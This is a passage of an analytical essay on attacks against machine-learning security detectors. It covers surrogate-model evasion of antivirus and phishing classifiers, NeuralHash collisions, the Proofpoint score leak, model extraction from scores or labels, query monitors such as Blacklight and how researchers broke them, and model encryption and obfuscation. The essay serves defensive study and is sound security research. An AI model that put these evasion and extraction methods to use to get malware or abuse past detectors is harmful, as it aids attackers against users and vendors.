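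|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, from iOS 16.2 | 12 | about 70,000 | about two thirds |
| NeuralHash, replacement model | 12 | not reported | not reported |
| PhotoDNA, stricter limit (150) | 1 | about 131,000 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, looser limit (175) | 32 | about 25,000 | 17.8% |

The earlier study had found no false matches at either limit and had reported misses below 1%. PhotoDNA produced false matches despite its much longer hash, and at the looser limit it produced more than NeuralHash did.

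These results support the flaw view more than the exposure view. The unaltered photos that collided would have had the same hash even if Apple had kept NeuralHash on a server and nobody had ever examined it. Exposure allowed outsiders to discover the problem and check an error rate that they would otherwise have had to take on trust. In this respect Apple's argument for inspectable software worked, although the inspection revealed a flaw in Apple's own system.

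Deliberate collisions, by contrast, may have required access to the model. An antivirus program has to reveal its verdict when it blocks a file, so an attacker can always learn something by submitting one. A server that silently compared photos with a database would reveal neither a hash nor a verdict, at least until an account had enough matches for Apple to disable it. An attacker without a copy of NeuralHash would therefore have had almost nothing to guide the search for a matching picture.

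## Detectors bypassed without access to the model

Cylance, Google and Apple all put their models on machines that outsiders controlled, so these cases can't show how well an attacker would have done with less access. Other researchers have tested this by withholding the model's parameters, and sometimes its features, from the attacker. The most useful experiments compare attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the same detector, because the difference in results suggests how much the extra knowledge helped.

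### A model on the server with its features on the device

In 2021 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky attacked a neural network it had trained to detect malicious Windows programs. The network was simple, and Kaspersky described it as similar to its product model. The training set had about 300 million files, half of them malicious. Kaspersky set the threshold so that one harmless file in 100,000 raised an alarm, and at that setting the network caught about 60% of the malicious test files.

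Kaspersky's researchers began with a white-box attack, using the network's parameters to calculate which additions to a file would lower its score fastest. They left the file's existing contents unchanged, so the program should still run. About 89% of the malicious files the network had caught then got past it.

They next assumed that the model ran on the company's servers while the customer's computer extracted the features. Kaspersky calls this arrangement typical of the industry. The law restricts what a vendor may upload from a customer's machine, and sending whole files would use too much bandwidth, but a list of features is small.

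This design hides the parameters, but the feature extraction code is on the device, where anyone can reverse-engineer it, and the product gives a verdict on any file the attacker scans. An attacker can therefore extract the features of a large collection of files, label each file with the product's verdict, and train a new model, called a surrogate model, on the features and labels. The attacker knows all of the surrogate's parameters, so they can run a white-box attack on it and then try the altered files on the real detector.

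Kaspersky's researchers built several surrogates whose layers differed from the original network's, and trained them on files not used to train the original. The changes that fooled the surrogates fooled the original about as often as the white-box attack had, and sometimes more often. The attack needed more computation steps, but an attacker would run them on the surrogate, where the vendor couldn't see them.

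AVID's *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, concludes that "feature knowledge is enough" for an attack. This is slightly too strong, since the attackers also had verdicts and a large collection of files. They also worked for the vendor, Kaspersky, so they didn't have to reverse-engineer anything, and they built surrogates of the same general kind as the target. The experiment changed the files' feature values within limits that a real file could roughly meet. Kaspersky says its products have other layers of detection, so fooling the network wouldn't by itself get malware past them. But if a well-resourced attacker can do this, a vendor that moves only the scoring to its servers gains little protection for the model.

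The same study casts some doubt on how much access to the parameters explains the Cylance bypass. Kaspersky's researchers looked for a single addition that would get most malicious files past the network, as the game's text had with Cylance's product. Their best addition worked on 17% of files, and using different additions for different groups of files raised this only to 25–30%. Both teams had full access to the model they attacked, so the much higher success rate against Cylance probably came from the bias in its model.

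Kaspersky expected attackers to have the most trouble when the vendor receives whole files and extracts the features itself, but didn't test that case.

### What each step down in knowledge cost

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, compared three levels of access to the Chrome classifier that Liang and colleagues had reverse-engineered. Lei's team ran 3,000 phishing sites through the classifier, and it caught only 305 (about 10%). Pourmohamad and colleagues found similarly low detection rates in other versions.

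Lei and colleagues then altered the code of the 305 pages without changing their appearance, function or web addresses. The white-box attacker knew the rules and weights, except for a minority of features that nobody had recovered. The gray-box attacker knew the rules but not the weights. The black-box attacker knew neither but could see the exact score after every change. The researchers also tried altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender that runs partly in the cloud. They limited this test to the 32 pages whose original versions had triggered it.

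| Knowledge of Chrome's classifier | Pages that got past Chrome | Average number of features changed | Pages that also got past Bitdefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 305 of 305 | 1.3 | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 305 of 305 | 6.0 | 16 of 32 |
| Scores only | 305 of 305 | 5.0 for 298 pages; the other 7 took 543 to 1,032 further additions | 26 of 32 |

The averages combine Lei and colleagues' figures for pages in different score ranges, with the number of changes used as a rough count of queries. Without the weights, an attacker needed about six changes per page instead of one or two. Losing access to the rules as well made no difference for most pages. The black-box attacker needed slightly fewer changes than the gray-box attacker, but the two used different search methods, so this doesn't mean that knowing the rules was a handicap.

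The seven difficult pages show how a lack of knowledge about the model could hinder an attacker. They still scored between 0.81 and 0.93 after the black-box attacker had altered everything that could safely be altered. The attacker then had to add harmless-looking material more or less at random, and most of it had no effect. The additions took at most 0.3 seconds per page on the researchers' computer, but a phisher who sent a thousand versions of one page to a vendor's server would be much easier to notice.

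This "black-box" attacker also had more information than the name suggests. Chrome doesn't normally display the score, so Lei and colleagues compiled their own copy of the browser that printed it, and they allowed unlimited queries. The experiment shows that an attacker can do without the parameters and the features, but this attacker still had the scores and could test without being observed. The attack used none of the rules recovered from Chrome, but the researchers designed it with a good general idea of what phishing classifiers look for.

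The Bitdefender result is harder to explain with the exposure view. Lei and colleagues knew nothing about how TrafficLight worked and had prepared the pages to fool Chrome's classifier, yet 26 of the 32 got through. The black-box attack, which relied on the least knowledge of Chrome's classifier, did best against Bitdefender. Lei and colleagues explain that the white-box attack made a few small changes suited to Chrome's rules, while the black-box attack changed more of the page in ways that didn't depend on those rules. The sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 26.

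Exposure still contributed, because Chrome's scores had guided the changes. If competing vendors' detectors look for similar things, exposing one may therefore help attackers bypass another, even if its vendor reveals nothing about it.

Lei and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares each new page with phishing pages the classifier has recently caught. It recognised all 915 altered pages, three made from each original, but it works only if the classifier has already caught the original. A phisher who tests drafts on a private copy of the classifier therefore has a further advantage, because the vendor may never receive an unaltered page.

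### Antivirus products that gave only verdicts

Most antivirus products tell the user only whether a file is malicious. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, tried to copy four of them from this information alone. They chose the four from the ten leading products for home users and did not name them. Using at most 4,000 queries to each product, and public data that they never submitted to it, they trained surrogate models that agreed with the products on about 97% to 99% of test files.

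A surrogate that copied a product closely did not always produce malware that evaded it. With the more successful of two methods for altering malware, most of the surrogates produced files that evaded two of the products more than 40% of the time, but none did very well against the other two. Attacking a product directly worked better but was slow, and one such attack had not finished after 24 hours. Rigaki and Garcia note that a vendor could easily detect a direct attack on a product connected to the internet.

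The direct version of the more successful method took 210 queries per file, so an attacker with 20 or more files to disguise would use fewer queries by building a surrogate first. The queries used to build the surrogate might also attract less attention, because they consist of thousands of different, unaltered files, while a direct attack submits hundreds of versions of the same file. A vendor that watches its servers for repeated versions of one file could miss the queries used to build a surrogate.

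More recent attacks have done better, though results vary widely between products. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) rearranged parts of malicious programs without changing what they did, and tested 1,000 of them on five antivirus products. The best version of the attack evaded Microsoft's ATP with 75% of files, McAfee with 52%, Comodo with 36%, ClamAV with 32% and Kaspersky with 13%. Against three detectors built by researchers, the success rate mostly exceeded 95%, even when the attack had no access to the detectors' scores. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reported a similar gap, with success rates of 74% to 97% against two research detectors and 32% to 48% against commercial products.

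Secrecy may not be the main protection for commercial products, even though most of them are closed and research detectors are public. ClamAV is open-source software with a public database of signatures, yet Ling and colleagues had less success with it than with the closed products of Microsoft, McAfee and Comodo. They didn't use the public signatures, and an attacker who read them would probably do much better, but secrecy can't be what protected ClamAV from this attack. Commercial products also combine several methods of detection, which Rigaki and Garcia consider one reason that they are harder to copy.

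The highest published bypass rate across a broad range of products comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*. They tested ClamAV and ten commercial products, including those of Microsoft, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee, and saw only the products' verdicts. By testing altered versions of a file, they worked out which small parts of the file determined each product's verdict. They then trained a surrogate for each product to predict those parts in new files. On average, 84% of the malicious files they altered using these predictions got past the product, and no product stopped more than 25%. In a separate test of 48 altered programs, 44 still worked.

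The study gives an average of about 67 queries per file, but the researchers trained each surrogate on about 100,000 malicious files, which comes to about 6.7 million queries per product. At the 1.9 seconds per file that Yang and colleagues report, examining those files on a local computer would take a little over two days. Any vendor would notice that many queries from one customer, so a server would probably have stopped this version of the attack, though it might not have stopped an attacker who cared about only a few files.

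Yang and colleagues also tested Ling and colleagues' method and found that it succeeded only 21% of the time on average. But they guided it with their surrogates' verdicts instead of the products' verdicts, so this figure probably understates what the method can do.

In 93% of their malicious files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 small positions, which looks more like signature matching than a machine-learning model weighing thousands of features. An attacker who can test files freely may therefore also get past the signatures that vendors keep as a second check on their models.

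Vendors' updates did little to make the surrogates obsolete. Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products after seven months, and the surrogates still agreed with the products on 95.9% of files, down from 97.5%. Because the retest used the original test files, it doesn't show whether malware altered at the start would still have got through. But it suggests that a vendor can't rely on routine updates to outpace an attacker who needs a few days to study a product.

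Nobody has published a white-box attack on these products, so it's unknown how much more an attacker with the parameters would have achieved. The 84% to 89% of files that got past Cylance isn't a comparable figure, because the researchers used different malware and the model had an unusual bias. Research detectors allow a fairer comparison. Lucas, Sharif and Bauer (2019) attacked the same three neural networks with and without knowledge of the models, and often achieved success rates near 100% in both settings, which leaves effort as the remaining difference in those cases.

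Bypassing a detector without access to its model can take little effort. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes such an attack on research detectors for Android apps, which got 78.8% of malware past them within 20 queries. So few queries would hardly stand out on a commercial service that counted them.

These studies show that attackers don't need a detector's parameters, but the studies are weaker evidence about the other forms of exposure. Rigaki and Garcia disconnected the products from the internet while they built their surrogates, Yang and colleagues had no limit on queries, and Ling and colleagues ran the products on their own machine. All three teams could therefore test locally and freely. Researchers have also found collisions in NeuralHash without using its parameters, and copied an email filter from scores that the company Proofpoint had leaked, but in both cases they could see more than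 a plain verdict.

### Whether criminals use knowledge of the model

Researchers, not criminals, produced all three of the headline cases, and none of them reported finding that a criminal had got there first.

At a 2022 seminar, people from industry complained to academics that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues took up this complaint in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, for cases in which someone had calculated changes to fool a model, and found none.

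They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing. In July 2022, the company's model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to judge. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades. Phishers can use old tricks, or happen to make an unusual page, without knowing anything about the model.

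The later study *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) says the same 9,000 pages evaded the detector, and treats them as evidence that real attackers are turning to evasion techniques. This goes further than the original account. A page the model sends to a human expert hasn't yet got past the company's defences, and the phisher may not have known that the model existed. The two studies agree that phishers rely more on their knowledge of phishing than on textbook attacks.

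That knowledge can be very effective. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise. The winners were also the last to submit their solution, while the third-placed team was the first, so the winners may have used fewer queries by spending more time thinking, which a query count does not measure.

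Some companies make it difficult for attackers even to guess. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, has several layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference. This supports the weaker version of the exposure view, because Facebook can use these defenses only while the attacker has to go through its servers.

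Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is the simplest explanation for the lack of calculated attacks. A phisher facing a classifier that misses six out of seven pages has little reason to spend a week reverse-engineering it. If detectors improved enough to stop the easier methods, model exposure might matter more to criminals than it does now.

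The evidence has not changed much since then. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, still reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used a model's gradients. However, it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for this claim, so it is not an independent search.

Attackers can also use knowledge of a model without gradients, as the Cylance researchers did. Whether criminals learn anything about detectors and act on it matters more than whether they use gradients. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian think that most real attackers have partial knowledge of their target. The attackers who guessed the features of Microsoft's cloud models fit this description, although they had no copy of the models.

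A supporter of the exposure view can reply that the public record would miss use by criminals, which is the use that matters. Criminals have no reason to announce that they have extracted a model, and incident databases depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. If the attack succeeds, the vendor sees only another missed file, and the file may not reveal how its maker found the right changes. Cylance would have seen the same thing if Ashkenazy and Zini had not disclosed their bypass.

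The phishing data have a similar gap, because the 9,000 pages were ones the model had classified with low confidence. An attacker who could calculate scores in advance might have pushed a page's score far enough below the threshold for the model to pass it with high confidence, and the experts would never have seen it. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

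The reply shows that quiet use is possible, but it is not evidence that it happens. The reply is also more persuasive for some attackers than for others. People who send out thousands of phishing pages can tolerate losing most of them, and there is fairly good evidence that they rely on simple tricks. An intruder who needs to get one file past a well-defended company's antivirus has much more to gain from studying the product first, and is also much less likely to appear in a month's worth of phishing pages.

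## Leaked scores and what hiding them achieves

The security company Proofpoint runs its email filter on mail systems that outsiders don't control. People who studied the filter in 2019 had no copy of its model, but they could read its scores because the filter wrote them into email headers, the technical information sent with each message.

### The Proofpoint case

NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, describes how anyone who collected enough scores could train a surrogate model, study it, and write emails that the real filter would score favourably. The entry refers to *42*, a conference talk that Landers and Pearce (2019) gave in September 2019 while working at Silent Break Security.

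An outsider could get the scores without access to anyone's mailbox. If they sent a message to an address that didn't exist, the mail server behind the filter might return it with the header still attached. Each message returned this way gave the sender the score for one input.

It is less certain that the surrogate got malicious mail delivered. AVID (2023) reports that the researchers' emails went undetected by the live system, but NVD mentions only better scores, obtained "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Neither source gives a success rate.

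Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the problem affected every version of the product, but rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The rating counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leaked scores but not any mail that got through because of them. Proofpoint explained that the leaked number was an interim score from one spam engine, and that the product did not use this score directly to block spam, or at all to detect viruses or malware. The vast majority of customers also had a newer engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The company changed its spam rules every five minutes. It recommended that customers have the filter check whether a recipient exists, which would prevent the returned messages, and said they could also remove the header.

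The newer engine is the strongest part of this reply, because an attacker who writes to invented addresses learns little about a model that adapts to a real person's mail. The point about the interim score is weaker, because that score may contribute to the verdict without deciding it directly, and an attacker benefits as long as the two tend to rise and fall together. The effect of changing the rules every five minutes depends on how much each change alters the scores. Seven months of vendors' updates, for example, did little to make Yang and colleagues' antivirus surrogates obsolete. Proofpoint did not say how quickly a copy of its engine would go out of date.

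Proofpoint's filter is a counterexample to the exposure view if that view concerns only models that vendors ship. If the view concerns anything outsiders can learn about a detector, the filter is one of the better examples of it, because the scores made the surrogate possible.

### Why an exact score is worth more than a verdict

A detector's verdict gives an attacker at most one bit of information. A score with five decimal places can take about 100,000 values, which is up to 17 bits. For a logistic model, an attacker can turn those extra bits directly into weights. Such a model squeezes a weighted sum t of the features into a score p between 0 and 1, and undoing that step recovers the sum:

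t = ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d

The attacker chose the feature values x₁ to x_d and has seen p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the constant b. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries determine all the unknowns, as long as no equation follows from the others. The invented detector has 20 features, so 21 queries were enough. Tramèr and colleagues note that random inputs almost always work, and that the attacker can choose them all in advance and submit them in one batch. The probabilities from their copied models differed from those of the originals by less than one part in a billion.

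The equations hold whether or not the detector blocks the input, so an attacker who sees scores can learn the weights from harmless inputs that never raise an alarm. If the attacker sees only verdicts, they have to find where the verdict changes, and the detector will block about half of the inputs they try near those points.

Exact outputs also help an attacker against deep networks, whose equations are not linear. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) explains the method for a common type of network in which each internal unit is either on or off. The output changes in a straight line as the input changes, until a unit switches and the slope changes abruptly. An attacker who sees exact outputs can locate these bends, and each reveals something about one unit's weights. With only labels, the attacker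 will miss most of them, because the label stays the same on both sides of the bend.

### What rounding and removing scores did

Score suppression means returning only a verdict, or a coarse or delayed answer, instead of the exact score. Tramèr and colleagues tested the mildest version in 2016 by rounding the scores of logistic models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but the attack still did far better than one that used labels alone.

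Rounding replaces each exact equation with a range. In a model with two classes, a score rounded to 0.50 could be anything from 0.495 to 0.505, which leaves t, the log-odds of the score, uncertain by only 0.04. A score rounded to 0.97 leaves t uncertain by about 0.35, and a score rounded to 1.00 sets no upper limit on t. An attacker can reduce this uncertainty by choosing inputs that score near 0.50.

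Rounding the scores affected decision trees differently. The attack on them used the scores to tell a tree's endpoints apart, and rounding gave some endpoints the same score. For several trees, rounding to three or four decimal places severely disrupted the attack.

Removing the scores altogether had a much larger effect. The table gives the average number of queries needed to copy each type of model and how closely the copy matched the original.

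| Type of model | With exact scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two classes | 41 (complete match) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Logistic, several classes | 260 (complete match) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

Hiding the scores made copying 20 to 100 times as expensive, but at the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon then charged, even 108,200 queries would have cost only about $11. In most of these experiments, the attacker could set the feature values directly. For two-class models, however, the attack worked about equally well when the service did some of the feature extraction itself, as an antivirus vendor's server might.

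*ES Attack* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about networks that classify images. Rounding the scores to two decimals did not hinder any of the attacks it tested. Rounding to one decimal weakened its own attack, and reducing the output to 0 or 1 weakened it further, but in most cases the copy was still over 80% accurate.

Cryptographers have since tried to recover a network's exact parameters from labels alone. Carlini and colleagues announced a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and reported extracting nearly a million parameters from an image classifier. Their tests on trained networks were not fully black-box. One step of the attack determines which side of a boundary switches each unit on, and Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that Carlini's team tested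 this step with access to the networks' internal values. The same researchers had already questioned the claim of polynomial running time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They showed that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, and that finding an input that turns it off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

Their 2026 paper reports what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks were tiny, with 64 or 96 internal units, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98% of random inputs. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries each and the larger ones about 106 billion. At a tenth of a second per answer, those queries would take roughly 17 and 335 years. The attacker also had to know the network's layout and be free to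 submit any numbers as input, which is impossible if the vendor's server extracts the features from real files.

Hiding the scores can therefore protect a deep network's exact parameters very well. It does much less to prevent a bypass, because an approximate copy is often enough. Yang and colleagues describe the loss of information from yes-or-no answers as severe, but they designed their surrogates to work despite it and got most of their altered malware past antivirus products.

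A surrogate's scores don't fully replace the real ones, though. In tests on Android malware detectors, *REPLICANT* found that choosing changes at random worked as well as two earlier attacks, and it treats this as evidence that attackers shouldn't rely on a surrogate's confidence. So a vendor that hides its scores takes useful information away from attackers, even if they have other ways to proceed.

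### The price of a blocked attempt

Counting queries understates the difficulty of attacking a security system, because some queries are riskier than others. A social network expects people to upload holiday photos, but it may suspend an account that keeps uploading banned images. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure an attack's cost as:

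cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_f)

Every query costs an attacker c₀, and a flagged query, one that the detector classifies as bad, costs an additional c_f. Facebook restricted accounts for a day after seven violations, but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. Debenedetti and colleagues used rules like these to estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

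Attacks that rely on verdicts alone were conspicuous by this measure. In tests on an image classifier, at least half of their queries were flagged, and for one attack 84% were. The attack that made the fewest queries had 244 of its 328 flagged.

Attackers can reduce this risk by making more queries. Suppose 1,000 small steps separate a harmless image from a banned one, and the attacker wants to find the first step that the detector flags. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, around five of them flagged. Starting at the harmless end and moving one step at a time may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to take large steps until an image is flagged, then return to the last unflagged image and take small steps from there. This needs at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same solution,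 in which the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

With such methods, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some attacks needed moderately more queries in total, while others needed hundreds of times as many. They also tried one of the attacks that needed fewer queries on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original version made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the stealthier one made 311, of which 79 were flagged. On a platform that restricted accounts after seven violations, the attacker would have needed 12 accounts instead of 25.

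Needing twelve accounts may not deter someone who wants to get one image through, but it would make disguising thousands expensive. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes how to adapt an attack to any ratio between the two costs. All of these experiments used images, in which an attacker can change any pixel slightly, but malware doesn't always allow such small changes.

Proofpoint's filter and Cylance's antivirus had both returned confidence scores, although Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that any security-critical system would. They added that attacks guided by scores would be easy to notice, because such attacks usually start from the harmful input and submit one flagged version after another. This is true of the attacks they had in mind, but when a linear model reveals exact scores, an attacker can also solve equations using harmless inputs, which is harder to notice.

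### Watching for suspicious queries

A vendor can also look for attacks in the sequence of queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that store past queries in a condensed form and compare each new query with them. If two are too similar, the system rejects the new one or bans the account, because an attacker searching for a bypass usually submits many slight variations of one input. Hiding scores should make these attacks easier to detect, since an attacker who sees only verdicts needs more variations.

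If the system compares only queries from the same account, an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. Blacklight, a monitor for image classifiers, therefore compares queries from all users. In its developers' tests, no attack succeeded. Blacklight clears its records once a day, and the developers calculated that an attacker who paused until each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

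Feng and colleagues confirmed that ordinary attacks failed against Blacklight, then broke it and three other monitors, one of them designed for malware. Each rejection gives the attacker some information about how similar two queries can be before the monitor rejects them. Their attack used early rejections to estimate that limit, then kept later queries far enough apart. The success rate of the best attacks rose from almost 0% to almost 100% with the monitors running throughout. Feng's team also modified the monitors in several ways, but none stopped the attack. A monitor is, in effect, a second detector whose decisions the attacker can see, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the first.

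The results are better for *MalProtect* (2023), a monitor for malware detectors that checks for signs of attack besides similarity. In its tests, attackers evaded unmonitored detectors more than 70% of the time on average, and detectors with earlier monitors more than 60% of the time in most cases. With MalProtect, the rate never went much above 18%. However, Feng and colleagues did not include MalProtect among the four systems they attacked, and an attacker who studies the monitor first may succeed more than 18% of the time.

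False alarms limit how strict any such monitor can be. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of monitors can detect at a given false alarm rate. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises comparisons between single queries because honest queries are sometimes unexpectedly alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera. An antivirus vendor would presumably have similar trouble with software companies that submit a new build of the same program every day.

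The opposite problem is that an attacker's queries can look ordinary. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against model copying, notes this about attackers who train surrogate models, as Rigaki and Garcia did using thousands of unrelated files.

### What customers lose

Proofpoint told customers that they could remove the header without affecting how well the product worked. But it also said that customers mainly used the header to see the scores in other services that handle the mail afterwards. A score helps an administrator with hundreds of alerts decide which to examine first. In the product that succeeded Cylance's, files scoring 60 or more count as unsafe. Without the number, a file at 61, which could easily be a false alarm, looks the same as one at 99.

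Vendors can keep some of this benefit by hiding the scores only from outsiders. Proofpoint's main recommendation does this by preventing the returned messages while leaving the header in place for the customer. But an attacker who buys the product, or controls a single mailbox behind it, can still send test messages and read their scores.

Some companies sell the score itself. All but one of the machine learning services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned confidence values, and Tramèr's team acknowledged that any restricted version must still be useful to honest customers. A fraud department, for example, can't set its own threshold if it receives only verdicts. The commercial image detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked grades each image from 1 to 5, which is enough for a customer to set a rough threshold but gives an attacker far less information than a precise score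 would.

A vendor of this kind also has trouble penalizing blocked attempts. Its customers pay it to judge questionable images, so it has to expect such images. The image detector charged the same for every query, whatever the result. If a social network used such a service, an attacker might be able to buy access to the same detector, adjust an image until it passed, and then upload it to the network.

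### Hidden scores on the customer's own machine

Hiding the score is much less effective when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. The program still has to compute the score and compare it with the threshold, even if the score never appears on the screen or in the log. Ashkenazy and Zini used Cylance's own code to score their files, and Lei and colleagues built a copy of Chrome that printed a score the browser normally doesn't show.

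An attacker who can't get at the score needs more queries, but on the device these take little effort. In the formula for an attack's cost, c₀ is a moment of computing time and, on a disconnected machine, c_f is zero. At 1.9 seconds per file, the speed of Yang and colleagues' antivirus tests, collecting the 108,200 labels needed to copy a small neural network would take less than two and a half days. Hiding scores on a server can force an attacker to either give up or make enough queries to become conspicuous, but hiding them on the device only delays the attack.

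Hiding the score would matter more if the attacker couldn't read the model either. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of devices whose hardware protects the model, such as a phone that recognises its owner, where an attacker holding the device might still have to work from verdicts alone. For ordinary antivirus programs and browsers, any such protection has to come mostly from the vendor encrypting or disguising the model.

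## Encrypting and obfuscating a model that ships to the device

A device normally has to decrypt a model before running it. To score a file or a picture, the processor needs the model's weights, or other numbers that give the same result, and the attacker may own the device. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates with numbers while they stay encrypted, would avoid this, but Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, consider it too slow for phones. The more practical protections all leave the model in usable form somewhere on the device, and they differ mainly in how hard that form is to reach.

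Trained models are also easier to find than ordinary program code. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that most apps run their models on one of a few engines, most of them open source, which read a model from a file and perform a limited set of standard operations. An attacker who has learned how one engine works can use that knowledge on other apps that run it. The researchers extracted the unencrypted model from SafetyCore, Google's filter for nude images on Android, and used it to make images that the filter misclassified.

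Even an unencrypted model has some accidental protection. Like Chrome's image classifier, phone models usually come in compact formats that don't support gradient calculation, and they often store each weight as a small whole number q. The file also contains a scale s and an offset z, and the engine uses them to recover the weight approximately:

w ≈ s · (q − z)

With a scale s = 0.02 and a zero point z = 10, a stored value of 36 stands for 0.02 × (36 − 10) = 0.52. The attacker also has s and z, so the rounding hides almost nothing.

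Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tested how often an attacker can convert an on-device model into a format that allows gradient calculation. They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models. Existing conversion tools worked on only 16 of them (6.6%), but the rate rose to 92.6% after the researchers automated repairs for common errors. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for earlier attacks using surrogate models, and the changes to the input were a hundred times smaller.

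This is a large benefit from having the real parameters, but its size depends on how good the surrogate is. Kaspersky's surrogates fooled its malware detector about as often as a white-box attack did.

### Encrypting the file

Many developers don't encrypt their models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), the model was a readable file that anyone could copy from the app. The researchers treated a model as encrypted if its bytes looked almost perfectly random. The share may have changed since then.

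Encryption protects the model file in storage and on its way to the phone. It should have little effect on speed, because the app only decrypts the model when loading it. But the decrypted copy then sits in memory, where someone running the app on their own phone can look for it.

Sun's team tried this on 82 apps. They got the machine learning features of 29 to run and extracted models from 18. The paper gives the success rate as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%. Many of the other 53 apps required something the researchers didn't have, such as a local bank account, so the rate for encrypted models in general could be quite different. The models in the 11 apps where extraction failed weren't necessarily safe, because the team deliberately used simple methods and allowed two hours per app.

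One of the apps detected malware with a model that used more than a thousand features, including the permissions a program requests. The developer had left the model readable but encrypted the list of features, much as Google hashed the features in Chrome's phishing classifier. The app had to decrypt the list to use it, and Sun's team recovered it at that point. Another developer had encrypted its models twice, but the team still recovered them.

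Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, still describe stealing a model as "far from trivial", because developers may use their own encryption methods and engines. That is fair for a first attempt on an unfamiliar product, but Cylance's encryption delayed the two researchers who attacked it by a week at most.

The same survey also questions whether a stolen model is enough for an attack, because a phone's owner usually chooses the model's input. Someone photographing a mole for a skin cancer app, for example, has no reason to alter the picture. This argument holds for many apps but not for security detectors, because they judge files, pages and messages made by strangers.

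### Disguising the structure

A vendor can make a model file's contents misleading instead of encrypting the file. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that gives each of a model's operations a meaningless name and moves the weights out of the model file into compiled code. It also records false sizes for the layers and adds connections and layers that do nothing. An attacker who opens the file can no longer tell how the network is structured, and the usual conversion tools fail.

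The researchers applied the tool to ten models, and the disguised versions gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. On average, the disguised versions took about 1% longer to run and used 20% more memory. They also made the software 3 to 60 megabytes larger, which some phone users would notice. The researchers took these measurements on a workstation, so the results are weak evidence of the effect on a phone's battery.

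A disguised operation still has to do the real calculation when it runs. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), written a year after *ModelObfuscator* by the same lead author and a partly different team, used this to attack the earlier tool. It observed disguised models as they ran and recovered 98.76% of the weights. It also distinguished fake operations from real ones 99.89% of the time, since removing a fake one doesn't change the result.

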